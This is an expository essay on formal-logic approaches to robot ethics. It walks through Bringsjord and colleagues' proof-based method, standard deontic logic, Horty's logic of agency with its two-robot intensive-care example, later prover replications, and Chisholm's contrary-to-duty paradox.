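# Proving robots ethical: logic-based and category-theoretic approaches and their limits

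## What problem is formal logic meant to solve in robot ethics?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines ethical principles to act on, or a procedure for working them out. It differs from the older ethics of computing, which concerns how people should use machines. In the 2011 anthology *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson illustrate the difference with vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one, whereas a Roomba moves around the room on its own. Little is at stake in cleaning a carpet, but a robot that looks after an elderly patient has to weigh several ethically significant factors at once, including in situations its designers did not foresee, and supervising its every movement would remove the benefit of having it.

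The philosopher James Moor distinguishes two ways of building such a machine. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers constrained it. Moor's examples include a cash machine programmed not to cheat the bank or the customer. An explicit ethical agent represents its situation and possible actions, and uses an ethical theory to assess those actions, much as a chess program assesses legal moves. Robots that use formal logic to reason about what they may do are explicit agents in Moor's sense. In this literature, "robot" means any artificial agent, with or without a body.

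Scattered work of this kind existed before anyone treated it as a field. In the autumn of 2005 AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, with Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen as co-chairs. The contents list that AAAI (2005) published shows no agreed method. It has papers on Asimov's laws of robotics, on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, on "bottom-up and top-down" models of moral faculties, and on what statistics could do for ethics. Logic was prominent all the same. Hibbard, in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, complained that every paper about implementation except one relied on it, and that nobody had considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. (Hibbard had a grievance, since the reviewers had turned down Hibbard's own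 submission.)

One of the logic papers came from a group around Selmer Bringsjord at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. The group's fuller statement followed a year later, in a special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* for which Anderson and Anderson (2006), in their *Guest Editors' Introduction*, described the aim as a machine whose decisions follow an acceptable ethical principle or set of principles. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, begin from three questions:

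1. How can people ensure that robots always behave ethically?
2. How can people know in advance that robots will do so, on the strength of reasons in clear English or another natural language?
3. How can people know in advance that the particular ethical code chosen by human overseers will constrain the robots?

The questions are distinct. A robot that happened never to do wrong would meet the demand for good behaviour, but its overseers would have no reason to expect that behaviour to continue. A robot that followed a benign code of its own devising, fully explained in English, would still not be following the code that the hospital had adopted. The choice of code matters because codes disagree. On some versions of utilitarianism, a robot ought to let one patient die so that surgeons can use the organs to save several others, and overseers who reject that verdict want to know that their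 robot will never act on it. The three questions are separate in the preprint of May 2006, but in the printed article Bringsjord and colleagues merged the demand for reasons in plain language with the demand that the chosen code bind the robot.

In an influential 2000 essay, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that powerful and immoral machines were on their way, and pessimists held that nobody could prevent this. Bringsjord and colleagues answered that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. By a deontic logic they mean a logic that formalises an ethical code, which can be any collection of ethical rules and principles. Logicians use the term a little differently. For them, deontic logic studies what follows from sentences containing words such as "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden",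 and a code is a set of formulas that someone writes in that logic. Two hospitals could therefore use the same logic but write different codes in it, and so give their robots opposite orders.

Bringsjord and colleagues take no side on which ethical code to write down. Under utilitarian ethics, the right action is the one that brings about the greatest net good, counting everyone affected equally. Under duty-based (deontological) ethics, whether an action is right depends on something besides its consequences, such as whether it breaks a promise or violates someone's rights. The group suggests that overseers could even mix the two, with a utilitarian rule for painkiller dosage and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

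In 2006, machines could not work with English directly, and Bringsjord and colleagues expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future, so they had a practical reason to use logic instead. A language model can now take Asimov's laws as an instruction in English, but the English wording still does not give it a definite set of consequences. Two careful readers may disagree about whether delaying a painkiller lets a human "come to harm", in the words of Asimov's first law, and whoever formalises the law has to settle the matter before the robot starts work. The hope of settling disputes by calculation is old, and Bringsjord and colleagues quote Leibniz, who imagined that philosophers who disagreed would one day sit down at their abacuses and calculate.

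### Three reasons for logic, and an objection to each

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that ethicists already work in the form that logic requires. Any bioethics textbook presents theories and dilemmas in declarative sentences, with arguments from some of those sentences to others. Utilitarians do attach numbers to outcomes, but their claim that one *ought* to do something is still a statement defended by argument. Bringsjord and colleagues go further and assert that ethicists never look for ways to reduce ethical concepts to "sub-symbolic" form, meaning a numerical format with no sentences.

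That "never" was already too strong at the 2005 symposium, where the philosopher Marcello Guarini presented a neural network that learned ethical classifications from examples (the exception in Hibbard's complaint). His paper addressed the dispute between generalists and particularists. Particularists hold that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, so no list of principles captures good moral judgement. If they are right, a formalised code will give wrong verdicts however carefully it is written. But Guarini also argued that principles seem to play an important part in revising ethical beliefs, which helps the logicists. Particularism threatens the logicists' account of where correct verdicts come from, but does less damage to the demand for reasons in plain language, because overseers who want reasons need statements at some point, whatever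 mechanism produced the verdict.

Another argument for using logic is its success in computing. Bringsjord and colleagues cite *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Logic in Computer Science* (Halpern, Harper and colleagues, 2001). Vardi's *And Logic Begat Computer Science* lists several applications: logic gates in hardware, the relational algebra behind databases, the specification and verification of software, the semantics of programming languages, and automated theorem proving.

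Unlike a hospital ward, however, most of the items on that list were built to obey logical rules. Doubts about relying on logic were familiar in AI long before 2006, and Drew McDermott had already turned against the logicist programme in an essay called *A Critique of Pure Reason*. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, summed up McDermott's target as the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking, and largely agreed with the criticism. How far this applies to robot ethics depends on how much of the robot's reasoning logic has to cover. Bringsjord and colleagues need only a proof that an action is permissible, not a logical theory of everything the robot sees, guesses and plans. But the proof uses facts about the ward, and the robot may have to get those facts by the kind of non-deductive reasoning McDermott had in mind.

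Bringsjord and colleagues rely most on an argument about trust. They see only two ways to establish that software deserves it. In the inductive approach, engineers run the program on test cases and pronounce it trustworthy after enough successes. In the deductive approach, they look for a proof that the program will behave as expected. A program that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are. Computer scientists had long known this point from Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His reason was the number of possible inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and an engineer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

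Testing and proof differ less sharply than this suggests. If a function has only a few possible inputs, an engineer can try them all, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the tests then amount to a proof. More importantly, trust comes in degrees. Doctors trust a drug because of trials, without proof that it will work on the next patient, and a safety engineer may reasonably aim for high confidence instead of certainty. A proof also leaves some doubt, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real machine and ward. The group itself says only that it does not see a method without logic, and does not claim that such a method must fail.

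### Formula, proof and counter-model

A formula is a statement in the fixed vocabulary of a logic, with a grammar that leaves no doubt about how to read it. The usual signs are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ∀ for "for all". A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is either a given or follows from earlier lines by one of a few permitted rules. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tom and Mary, and their example, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

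1. Loves(mary, tom). Given.
2. ∀x ∀y (Loves(x, y) → Loves(y, x)). Given: whenever one person loves another, the other returns it.
3. Loves(mary, tom) → Loves(tom, mary). From line 2, with Mary for x and Tom for y.
4. Loves(tom, mary). From lines 1 and 3, by *modus ponens*, the rule that takes one from P and P → Q to Q.

Logicians write Φ ⊢ P when the formula P can be proved from the set of givens Φ, and Φ ⊬ P when it cannot. Provability depends on the givens. For example, line 4 no longer follows if line 2 is removed. We can show this with a counter-model, which is a situation where the givens are true and the conclusion is false. In this case, the remaining given is true and the conclusion false if Mary loves Tom but Tom does not love her. Because the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, a single counter-model shows that no proof exists, without a search through every possible proof.

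Failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, may run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counter-model, and for a logic with ∀ no program can settle every such question. When a robot has no verdict to act on for this reason, Bringsjord and colleagues have it suspend its behaviour and consult its human overseers.

The overseers must then be able to follow the reasoning, which affects the choice of proof system. Many automatic provers use resolution, whose output hardly anyone outside the profession can read. The group insists instead on natural deduction, in which a proof proceeds the way mathematicians and philosophers argue. They suppose something, see what follows, and drop the supposition when they no longer need it. The group intends to supply reasons in plain English this way. The Tom and Mary proof also shows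 that a readable proof can contain a false claim, since every step is correct but line 2 is false of most people's experience of love.

### Standard deontic logic

Reasoning about duties in formal logic requires a symbol for "ought". Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds a single operator, O, to the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". OP means that P ought to be the case. Prohibition and permission are defined using O. P is forbidden if O¬P holds, and permitted if O¬P does not hold, written ¬O¬P. SDL has three kinds of axiom and two rules.

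| | Formula or rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | All tautologies | Anything true by its logical form alone, such as P ∨ ¬P |
| A2 | O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ) | If it ought to be that P brings Q with it, and P ought to be, then Q ought to be |
| A3 | OP → ¬O¬P | If P ought to be, its opposite is not also something that ought to be |
| Modus ponens | From P and P → Q, infer Q | |
| Necessitation | If ⊢ P, then ⊢ OP | If logic alone proves P, it also proves that P ought to be |

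Suppose it ought to be that any nurse who gives a drug records it, and it ought to be that the nurse gives the drug. Then, by A2, it ought to be that the nurse records it. A3 excludes conflicts of duty. Given the definition of permission, it also means that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

The rule of necessitation, which Bringsjord and colleagues gloss as "if P is proved, then it ought to be the case that P", applies only when P can be proved without any givens. This is why the notation ⊢ P has nothing to the left of the sign. The rule alarms newcomers because it can sound as if it makes every fact a duty. It does apply to "The patient is in pain or is not in pain", which can be proved from no givens. If the robot has "The patient is in pain" on file, the rule doesn't apply to that statement, even if it is true, because the robot holds it as a given. If an engineer let the prover apply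 necessitation to facts on file, the robot would infer from a patient's pain that the patient ought to be in pain.

A counter-model shows that the formula P → OP is not a theorem of SDL. The usual semantics for SDL, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. At least one world is always acceptable from the standpoint of ours, and OP is true here if P is true in all the acceptable worlds. Suppose P means that the patient is in pain, and the patient is in pain in our world but not in the only acceptable one. Then P is true and OP is false. If the two worlds are swapped, OP is true and P is false, as with any unmet obligation. A logical truth, by contrast, holds in every world, including the acceptable ones, so it is always obligatory.

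In 1926 Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic, but its axioms imply that A is obligatory if and only if A is the case. *Mally's Deontic Logic* (Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari, 2026) reports that Mally found some of the system's consequences surprising but defensible, while almost all later logicians have rejected this equivalence. Standard deontic logic (SDL) does not have this consequence, but it still makes every logical truth obligatory, so it implies, oddly, that it ought to be raining or not raining. Uzquiano, in *Deontic Logic*, offers a harmless reading in which OP means that P follows from what some system of norms requires. A logical truth follows from anything, so it also follows from the norms.

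Other consequences are harder to accept. P → (P ∨ Q) is a tautology, so necessitation gives O(P → (P ∨ Q)), and A2 then gives OP → O(P ∨ Q). So if it ought to be that the robot gives the drug, then it ought to be that the robot gives the drug or pours it down the sink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes A2, A3 and necessitation as contestable. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm showed that formalizing an ordinary story about a neglected duty in SDL produces a contradiction.

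The more immediate problem for a robot is that SDL cannot represent agents. It can express that a patient's pain ought to stop, but not whether this robot, another robot or the night nurse has the duty to stop it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use MADL for their worked example, which involves two robots on a night shift in intensive care. MADL is Yuko Murakami's axiomatised version of a logic by the philosopher John Horty, and it can express what a particular agent ought to bring about.

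## How does a robot prove that an action is permitted?

A robot's proof needs premises, and people write nearly all of them before the robot goes on duty. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the work in roughly this order:

1. Human overseers choose an ethical code and state it in English. A hospital's code has to sort the relevant medical procedures into permissible, forbidden and obligatory ones, depending on the context.
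2. Logicians translate the code into formulas of a chosen logic.
3. They add a vocabulary, with terms such as "patient" and "medication", and general axioms with no ethical content. One such axiom might be that if noon is later than ten o'clock, and ten is later than eight, then noon is later than eight, and likewise for any other three times.
4. They add a domain description, which holds the facts about one particular workplace, such as the floor plan of the hospital.
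5. Engineers program the axioms and rules of the logic into a computer, and a theorem prover tries to derive from all these formulas that a proposed action is permissible.
6. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers investigate. They work with an interactive system that can call on provers and on model finders, which are programs that look for counter-models.

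Bringsjord and colleagues expected the code, the axioms and the domain description to total no more than about four million formulas, which they thought was few enough for the provers of 2006 to produce an answer in time.

The method aims to ensure that robots take only permissible actions, and that they perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". The first condition alone would let a robot stay in its charging dock all night, as long as staying there didn't count as an action. The second requires the robot to deliver the painkillers when that is obligatory.

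A robot that must prove an action is permitted cannot rely on its ethical code's silence. An action is permitted only if there is no duty to refrain from it, so the prover has to show that no such duty exists. A prohibition lets it show this only for the opposite of the forbidden action. Standard deontic logic and MADL both rule out conflicts of duty, so from a ban on switching off life support, the prover can derive that the robot may leave it on. It cannot derive permission for unrelated actions. If the ban is the whole code, for example, the robot cannot prove that it may open the blinds, because there is a counter-model in which opening them is forbidden too. The overseers therefore have to state what is allowed as well as what is forbidden.

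A faster prover would not eliminate calls for help. Better software can fix cases where the prover runs out of time, but when the ethical code leaves a question open, neither permission nor prohibition follows from it, and only the overseers can settle the matter. Waiting for them can cause harm. A robot that monitors a ventilator can usually stop and wait while the ventilator keeps running, but if a robot stops while bringing a drug to a patient in pain, the patient goes without it until somebody answers the call.

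### Horty's logic of agents

MADL, the logic used in the hospital example, has two operators that standard deontic logic (SDL) lacks. For a robot R1, Δ[R1]P means that R1 sees to it that P, and ⊙[R1]P means that R1 ought to see to it that P.

John Horty explains both in terms of a moment of choice. The world may continue from that moment in many ways, called histories, and each agent has some actions to choose from. An agent's choice of action rules out some histories but seldom leaves just one, because other agents are choosing too. R1 sees to it that P if P is true in every history that R1's action leaves open. Any combination of the agents' actions is possible, so no agent can block another's choice.

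Horty defines "ought" using a number for how good each history is. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) gives the definition for agents with finitely many actions. One action dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. R1 ought to see to it that P if every optimal action guarantees P.

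Bringsjord and colleagues stress that ⊙[R1]P does not mean "it ought to be the case that R1 sees to it that P". The second can be true while the first is false when an action is a gamble. Suppose R1 can either operate, with a result worth 10 or 0 depending on factors outside its control, or wait, with a result worth 5 for certain. In the best history R1 operates, so if only the best history is acceptable, it ought to be the case that R1 operates. But neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and R1 has no duty to operate.

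This definition does not depend on what the agent knows. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss a puzzle of Horty's in which an agent wins €10 for betting correctly on whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails, and nothing for a wrong bet or no bet. The agent knows that it ought to win, but not which bet would win. Similarly, a robot with two unlabelled syringes could prove that it ought to relieve the patient's pain without knowing which syringe to use. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a second, "subjective" ought, which takes account of every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the real one and never requires what the agent could not knowingly do. The hospital example uses only the first kind of ought, so its robots have duties whether or not they know how to fulfil them.

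A prover works from axioms, but Horty defined his logic in terms of models. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (Murakami, 2004) supplied axioms for a simplified version of the logic, which is also decidable. Murakami did not think the result essentially different from SDL and warned that the old paradoxes recur, such as the duty to give the drug or pour it down the sink. The advantage is that every duty now belongs to an agent, because, as *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami, 2007) explains, "ought" attaches only to formulas about what an agent does.

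### Two robots on a night shift

The hospital example is set in 2020, then still in the future. R1 looks after H1, a trauma patient on life support who should gradually come off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. Each robot could do one bad thing. R1 could terminate H1's life support without authorisation (*term* in the formulas) so that surgeons can use her organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay H2's drug (*delay*) to conserve the hospital's limited funds.

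R1's choice determines the row of the following table, and R2's choice determines the column.

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 keeps life support on** | (+!!), the best outcome | (−), bad |
| **R1 ends life support** | (−!), quite bad | (−!!), the worst outcome |

Each cell corresponds to a formula. The one for the best outcome is (Δ[R1]¬term ∧ Δ[R2]¬delay) → (+!!).

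Bringsjord and colleagues chose symbols over numbers for these labels so as not to suggest that outcomes must be evaluated in a utilitarian way. The prover treats (+!!) as a plain sentence letter, and no formula ranks it above (−!!). If the labels were values in Horty's sense, both robots' duties would follow from the definition of ⊙, and nobody would have to write an ethical code. Keeping life support on gives a better result than ending it whatever R2 does, and giving the drug gives a better result than delaying it whatever R1 does.

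The duties therefore come from the codes, of which there are four. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and covers R2, and O* extends it to R1. (The letter O names a code here and has nothing to do with SDL's operator.)

| Code | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → ⊙[R1]term | R1 ought to end H1's life support |
| J* | (J* → J) ∧ (J* → ⊙[R2]delay) | J holds, and R2 ought to delay H2's drug |
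| O | O → ⊙[R2]¬delay | R2 ought to see to it that H2's drug is not late |
| O* | (O* → O) ∧ (O* → ⊙[R1]¬term) | O holds, and R1 ought to keep H1's life support on |

The starred codes need their brackets. Bringsjord and colleagues printed O* → O ∧ O* → ⊙[R1]¬term without any, and under the usual conventions O* then does not imply O, so the proof below could not start. Their English version makes the intended meaning clear, although under J* it mistakenly gives R1 the duty to delay the drug, which the formula gives to R2. A human reader corrects such errors almost without noticing, but a prover would use the wrong formula as its premise.

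The question for the prover is whether the best outcome follows once a given code is in force. For O* it does:

1. O*. Supposed.
2. O* → O. Given, from code O*.
3. O* → ⊙[R1]¬term. Given, from code O*.
4. O → ⊙[R2]¬delay. Given, from code O.
5. (Δ[R1]¬term ∧ Δ[R2]¬delay) → (+!!). Given, from the table of outcomes.
6. ⊙[R1]¬term → Δ[R1]¬term. Given: R1 meets this obligation.
7. ⊙[R2]¬delay → Δ[R2]¬delay. Given: R2 meets this obligation.
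8. O. From lines 1 and 2.
9. ⊙[R2]¬delay. From lines 8 and 4.
10. ⊙[R1]¬term. From lines 1 and 3.
11. Δ[R1]¬term. From lines 10 and 6.
12. Δ[R2]¬delay. From lines 9 and 7.
13. (+!!). From lines 11, 12 and 5.

This proof compares codes and does not show that any single action is permitted. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes the example as a way to decide which code should be operative. But line 10 establishes that R1 ought to keep life support on, and a proof of permission takes only a few more steps. Suppose R1 also ought to end life support. Then R1 ought to do both at once. In Horty's logic "ought" implies "can", so R1 would need an available action that achieves both, and there is none. R1 therefore has no duty to end life support, so by definition it is permitted to keep it on.

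### From "ought" to "does"

In lines 6 and 7, the proof moves from what the robots ought to do to what they do. Bringsjord and colleagues call the premise behind this step a "natural and key assumption", but the version they printed covers only what they call stringent obligations. For R1 it reads ⊙[R1]⊙[R1]P → Δ[R1]P, which means that if R1 ought to see to it that R1 ought to see to it that P, then R1 sees to it that P. They compare an ordinary obligation to arrive on time for a meeting with the more demanding obligation to see to it that one is obligated to arrive on time.

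Line 10 contains only one "ought", so the printed assumption does not apply to it yet. The axioms that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list for Horty's logic supply the missing step. They use a further operator for what is settled, meaning true whatever anyone now chooses. Let P stand for "life support stays on":

1. ⊙[R1]P. This is line 10 of the proof.
2. Either it is settled that ⊙[R1]P, or it is settled that ¬⊙[R1]P. This is an axiom. R1's duties depend on a comparison of all its available actions, and the comparison comes out the same whichever action R1 then picks.
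3. It is settled that ⊙[R1]P. Whatever is settled is true, so the other alternative would contradict step 1.
4. ⊙[R1]⊙[R1]P. By another axiom, R1 ought to see to whatever is settled, since every action guarantees it and so the optimal ones do.

The printed assumption now gives Δ[R1]P, and the proof goes through. However, the repair also makes a double "ought" equivalent to a single one, because the implication holds in the other direction too. If R1 had the double obligation but not the single one, the absence of the single one would be settled, so R1 ought to see to that absence as well, and no action could satisfy both demands. This logic therefore can't distinguish ordinary obligations from stringent ones, though the distinction may make sense in English, and the assumption amounts to saying that the two robots do everything they ought to do.

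Bringsjord and colleagues remark that their formula has the same form as a theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, but the assumption is not a theorem of Horty's logic. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give a model in which a cyclist, Jade, ought to keep to the left side of a British road but rides on the right in one possible situation. In their semantics an "ought" has the same truth value in every situation open at the moment of choice, so even in that situation Jade ought to keep left and ought to see to it that this duty holds. The logic allows agents to break their duties, so someone has to add the premise that R1 and R2 never will.

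Given that premise, both target conditions follow whatever the code contains. A robot that does everything it ought to do performs its obligatory actions. It also performs no forbidden ones, because forbidding an action means obliging the robot to see to it that the action does not happen. The thirteen lines prove that if both robots fulfil their duties under code O*, the best outcome follows. That is useful to know before a hospital adopts the code, but it gives no evidence that R1 fulfils its duties.

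The assumption is less far-fetched for a robot than for a person, because engineers can build a controller that carries out an action as soon as the prover derives a duty to perform it. But the controller would respond only to duties the prover had already derived, while the assumption covers every duty the robot has.

### Why code O falls short

The prover finds no proof of the best outcome, (+!!), from J, J* or O. In a simple counter-model for O, that code is the only one in force on some night. R2 ought to give the drug on time and does so. R1 has no duty either way about life support, and ends it. Code O's formula and the outcome formulas are true, and so is the assumption that the robots meet their obligations, since R1 has broken none. But the outcome is (−!), so (+!!) does not follow from O.

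Bringsjord and colleagues conclude from the four answers that the best result "can be obtained only if" O* is operative, but the answers do not support so strong a claim. If R1 instead leaves life support on in the counter-model, although no code requires it, the best outcome occurs with only code O in force. Failure to prove (+!!) from O shows that O does not ensure the best outcome, but that outcome may still occur.

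The failure is more serious under J. J and the assumption together imply that R1 ends life support, so the robots cannot both do what the best outcome requires. Even then, the prover could not show that (+!!) is false without a further formula stating that no two outcomes occur together, because the outcome formulas are one-way conditionals. If an overseer received only a "no" for both codes, they would not learn that O needs one more rule and that J contains a rule that must be removed.

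The counter-model for O also departs from the general method, under which a robot acts only if it can prove that the action is permitted. Code O provides no proof that R1 may end life support, so R1 should have stopped and called the overseers. No formula in the example represents that rule. If the rule were in force, O would be safer than the prover's answer suggests, because R1 would presumably leave the machine running while it waited.

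### Checking the example with other software

Bringsjord and colleagues invite sceptical readers to check the reasoning with any standard theorem prover for first-order logic. This logic has "for all" but no operators such as ⊙, so readers can treat "R1 ought to keep life support on" as the name of a formula and add a predicate that marks formulas as theorems.

In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) rewrote the example in SDL, citing Murakami's view that the two logics do not differ in essentials. In SDL, "R1 ends life support" is an ordinary sentence with no operator for agency. They then translated the formulas into a description logic, one of a family of logics for categories and relations that has efficient provers, and ran the prover Hyper on the result.

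Hyper looks for contradictions, so Furbach and colleagues gave it the codes, the outcome formulas, the statement that O* is in force, and the statement that the best outcome is permitted to fail. Hyper showed that these cannot all be true together. Further tests showed that J, J* and O are not sufficient for the best outcome. The test for O* took about 2.6 seconds, including 0.048 seconds for the proof and the rest for translation. Pellet, a second reasoning program, took about 2.5 seconds.

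The rewriting required Furbach and colleagues to add versions of the outcome formulas that hold in every acceptable world. A duty in SDL concerns the acceptable worlds, and an outcome formula that is true in the actual world need not be true in those worlds. With these additions, if O* is in force, life support stays on and the drug arrives on time in every acceptable world. The best outcome therefore occurs in all of them, which in SDL means that it ought to occur.

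The test does not show that the best outcome will occur, because Furbach and colleagues did not assume that the robots meet their obligations. All their formulas can be true on a night when O* is in force, R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug. They nevertheless describe the test as showing whether the best outcome "will come to pass", and a short version, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015), calls the outcome "guaranteed" when the code is operative. The replication confirms, with independent software and a simpler logic, that the duties in O* together require the best outcome. It does not reproduce lines 11 and 12 of the original proof, where the robots act.

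Automatic proof search in Horty's own logic took longer to develop. Bringsjord's group had encoded the logic in a system called Athena in 2005, and Athena could verify proofs in it. But the group had not specified a search that was sure to stop, and a failed search came with no explanation. People had to help, which Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, explained by saying that "machines are such dim reasoners". Lyon and van Berkel have since published a procedure that always stops and returns either a proof or a counter-model. The hard part was ensuring that it stops. They show that a search without a check for loops can run forever on a short formula, even with just two agents and two choices each, as in the hospital example.

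Their procedure can also test whether an action that an agent is considering complies with a set of duties and facts, which comes close to what a robot has to do under the 2006 method. When a duty does not follow, the counter-model shows why. In one of their examples, Yara has promised to return a hammer to a friend before noon and knows that walking to the friend's house would get her there in time. The procedure finds a counter-model in which Yara arrives before noon without walking, perhaps by bus, so she has no duty to walk. She would have that duty if walking were the only way to arrive in time. Lyon and van Berkel caution that such methods may be too slow for decisions that an agent has to make in real time.

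## What happens when duties conflict or have already been broken?

The hospital proof assumes that both robots do everything they ought to do, but the people working with them will sometimes fail in their duties. Bringsjord and colleagues list this first among the problems that threaten their method. They concede that their two conditions, under which robots take only permissible actions and perform the obligatory ones, do not cover a situation that is already immoral. A robot may come on duty after a surgeon has walked out on a patient, and must then work out what ought to happen given that somebody has done wrong. A duty that applies only once someone has broken another duty, such as the duty to apologise to a friend one has hurt, is called a contrary-to-duty obligation.

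Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paradox shows how badly SDL handles such duties. In Chisholm's example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. Jones is a surgeon in the version by Bringsjord and colleagues. Let s mean that Jones performs a lifesaving operation, and t that he tells the patient he will perform it.

1. Os. Given: Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t). Given: it ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
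3. ¬s → O¬t. Given: if Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Given: Jones does not operate.
5. Os → Ot. From line 2 by axiom A2, which carries "ought" across a conditional.
6. Ot. From lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O¬t. From lines 4 and 3 by modus ponens.
8. ¬O¬t. From line 6 by axiom A3, which excludes conflicts of duty.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction. Yet the story itself is consistent, and Bringsjord and colleagues say they would bet that it has happened in some hospital.

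The "ought" covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only its second half in line 3. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report machine-checked results for all four combinations of these forms. Only the combination above is inconsistent, but in each of the others at least one line follows from another and is redundant. For example, if line 2 becomes s → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, because in SDL a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. For the same reason, "if Jones operates, he ought to keep it from the patient" also follows. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1, but so does O(¬s → t), which means it ought to be that if Jones does not operate, he tells the patient he will.

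### From one conflict to every duty

Without axiom A3, lines 6 and 7 would be an ordinary conflict of duties, like having promised one friend that you will attend a meeting and another that you will stay away. But the rest of SDL would still imply, from that single conflict, a duty to do everything.

The derivation uses a step that has already caused trouble, from the duty to give a drug to the duty to give it or pour it down the sink. This is Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross published in 1941 with a letter that someone ought to mail, and therefore ought to mail or burn. Some philosophers answer that the conclusion is true but misleading, since nobody who knew that the letter ought to be mailed would say only that it ought to be mailed or burned. That is a fair answer as long as the robot also remembers the original duty and obeys it. It is less reassuring when the robot has a conflicting duty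 as well. Let q mean that R1 ends its patient's life support:

1. Ot. Given.
2. O¬t. Given.
3. O(t ∨ q). From line 1, by the step in Ross's paradox.
4. O(¬t → q). From line 3, since "t or q" is equivalent to "if not t, then q".
5. O¬t → Oq. From line 4 by A2.
6. Oq. From lines 2 and 5 by modus ponens.

Conflicting duties about what Jones should tell one patient imply a duty to end another patient's life support. The same reasoning could derive any other duty, including a duty not to end it, a problem logicians call deontic explosion.

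*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) lists the logician Goble's requirements for a logic that tolerates conflicts. The logic must treat conflicts as consistent, avoid the explosion, and account for arguments that seem plainly valid. The last requirement is hard to combine with the others. Existing logics block the explosion by giving up either Ross's step, or the rule that combines two duties into one, or the classical principle that anything follows from a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a valid-seeming argument that these logics reject. Suppose I have promised both to meet Jones and not to meet him. I also ought to visit Tom, and ought to hand him a letter if I do. Surely I ought to hand over the letter, which has nothing to do with Jones, but none of the three kinds of logic allows this inference.

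Adaptive logics try to limit the damage by suspending the rules of SDL only for the duties that conflict. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte present one that combines duties "as much as possible" and agrees with SDL when there are no conflicts. In *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, however, Nair argues that no deontic logic can make sense of reasoning about conflicting obligations, and starts instead from the reasons that explain why people have obligations.

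Tolerating conflicts does not help much with Jones, because his story does not seem to contain one. He has failed in one duty, and a different duty now applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out another oddity that remains without A3. Lines 1 and 7 of Chisholm's paradox together give O(s ∧ ¬t), so Jones ought to operate and not tell the patient, even though the duty not to tell was meant to apply only if he does not operate.

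### Putting the condition inside the duty

A popular fix replaces the combination of O and → with a single two-place operator. O(¬t | ¬s) means that, given that Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. An unconditional duty is then a conditional duty whose condition is trivially true.

The usual way to give this operator a meaning is to rank possible worlds from better to worse, as Bengt Hansson did in 1969. O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. For the surgery example, the following ranking will do:

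| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| Best | Operates and tells the patient |
| Second | Neither operates nor says that he will |
| Worst | Operates without telling the patient, or says that he will operate and does not |

Jones operates in the best world, so he ought to operate. He tells the patient in the best world where he operates and keeps quiet in the best world where he doesn't, so he ought to tell the patient if he operates and keep quiet if he doesn't. All three duties hold even if the actual world is in the second row. None follows from the others, since a different ranking could make any one of them false while leaving the other two true. This removes the paradox, but somebody has to supply the ranking. The outcome labels in the hospital example, from (+!!) to (−!!), could remain mere sentence letters, whereas here the order of the outcomes determines the duties.

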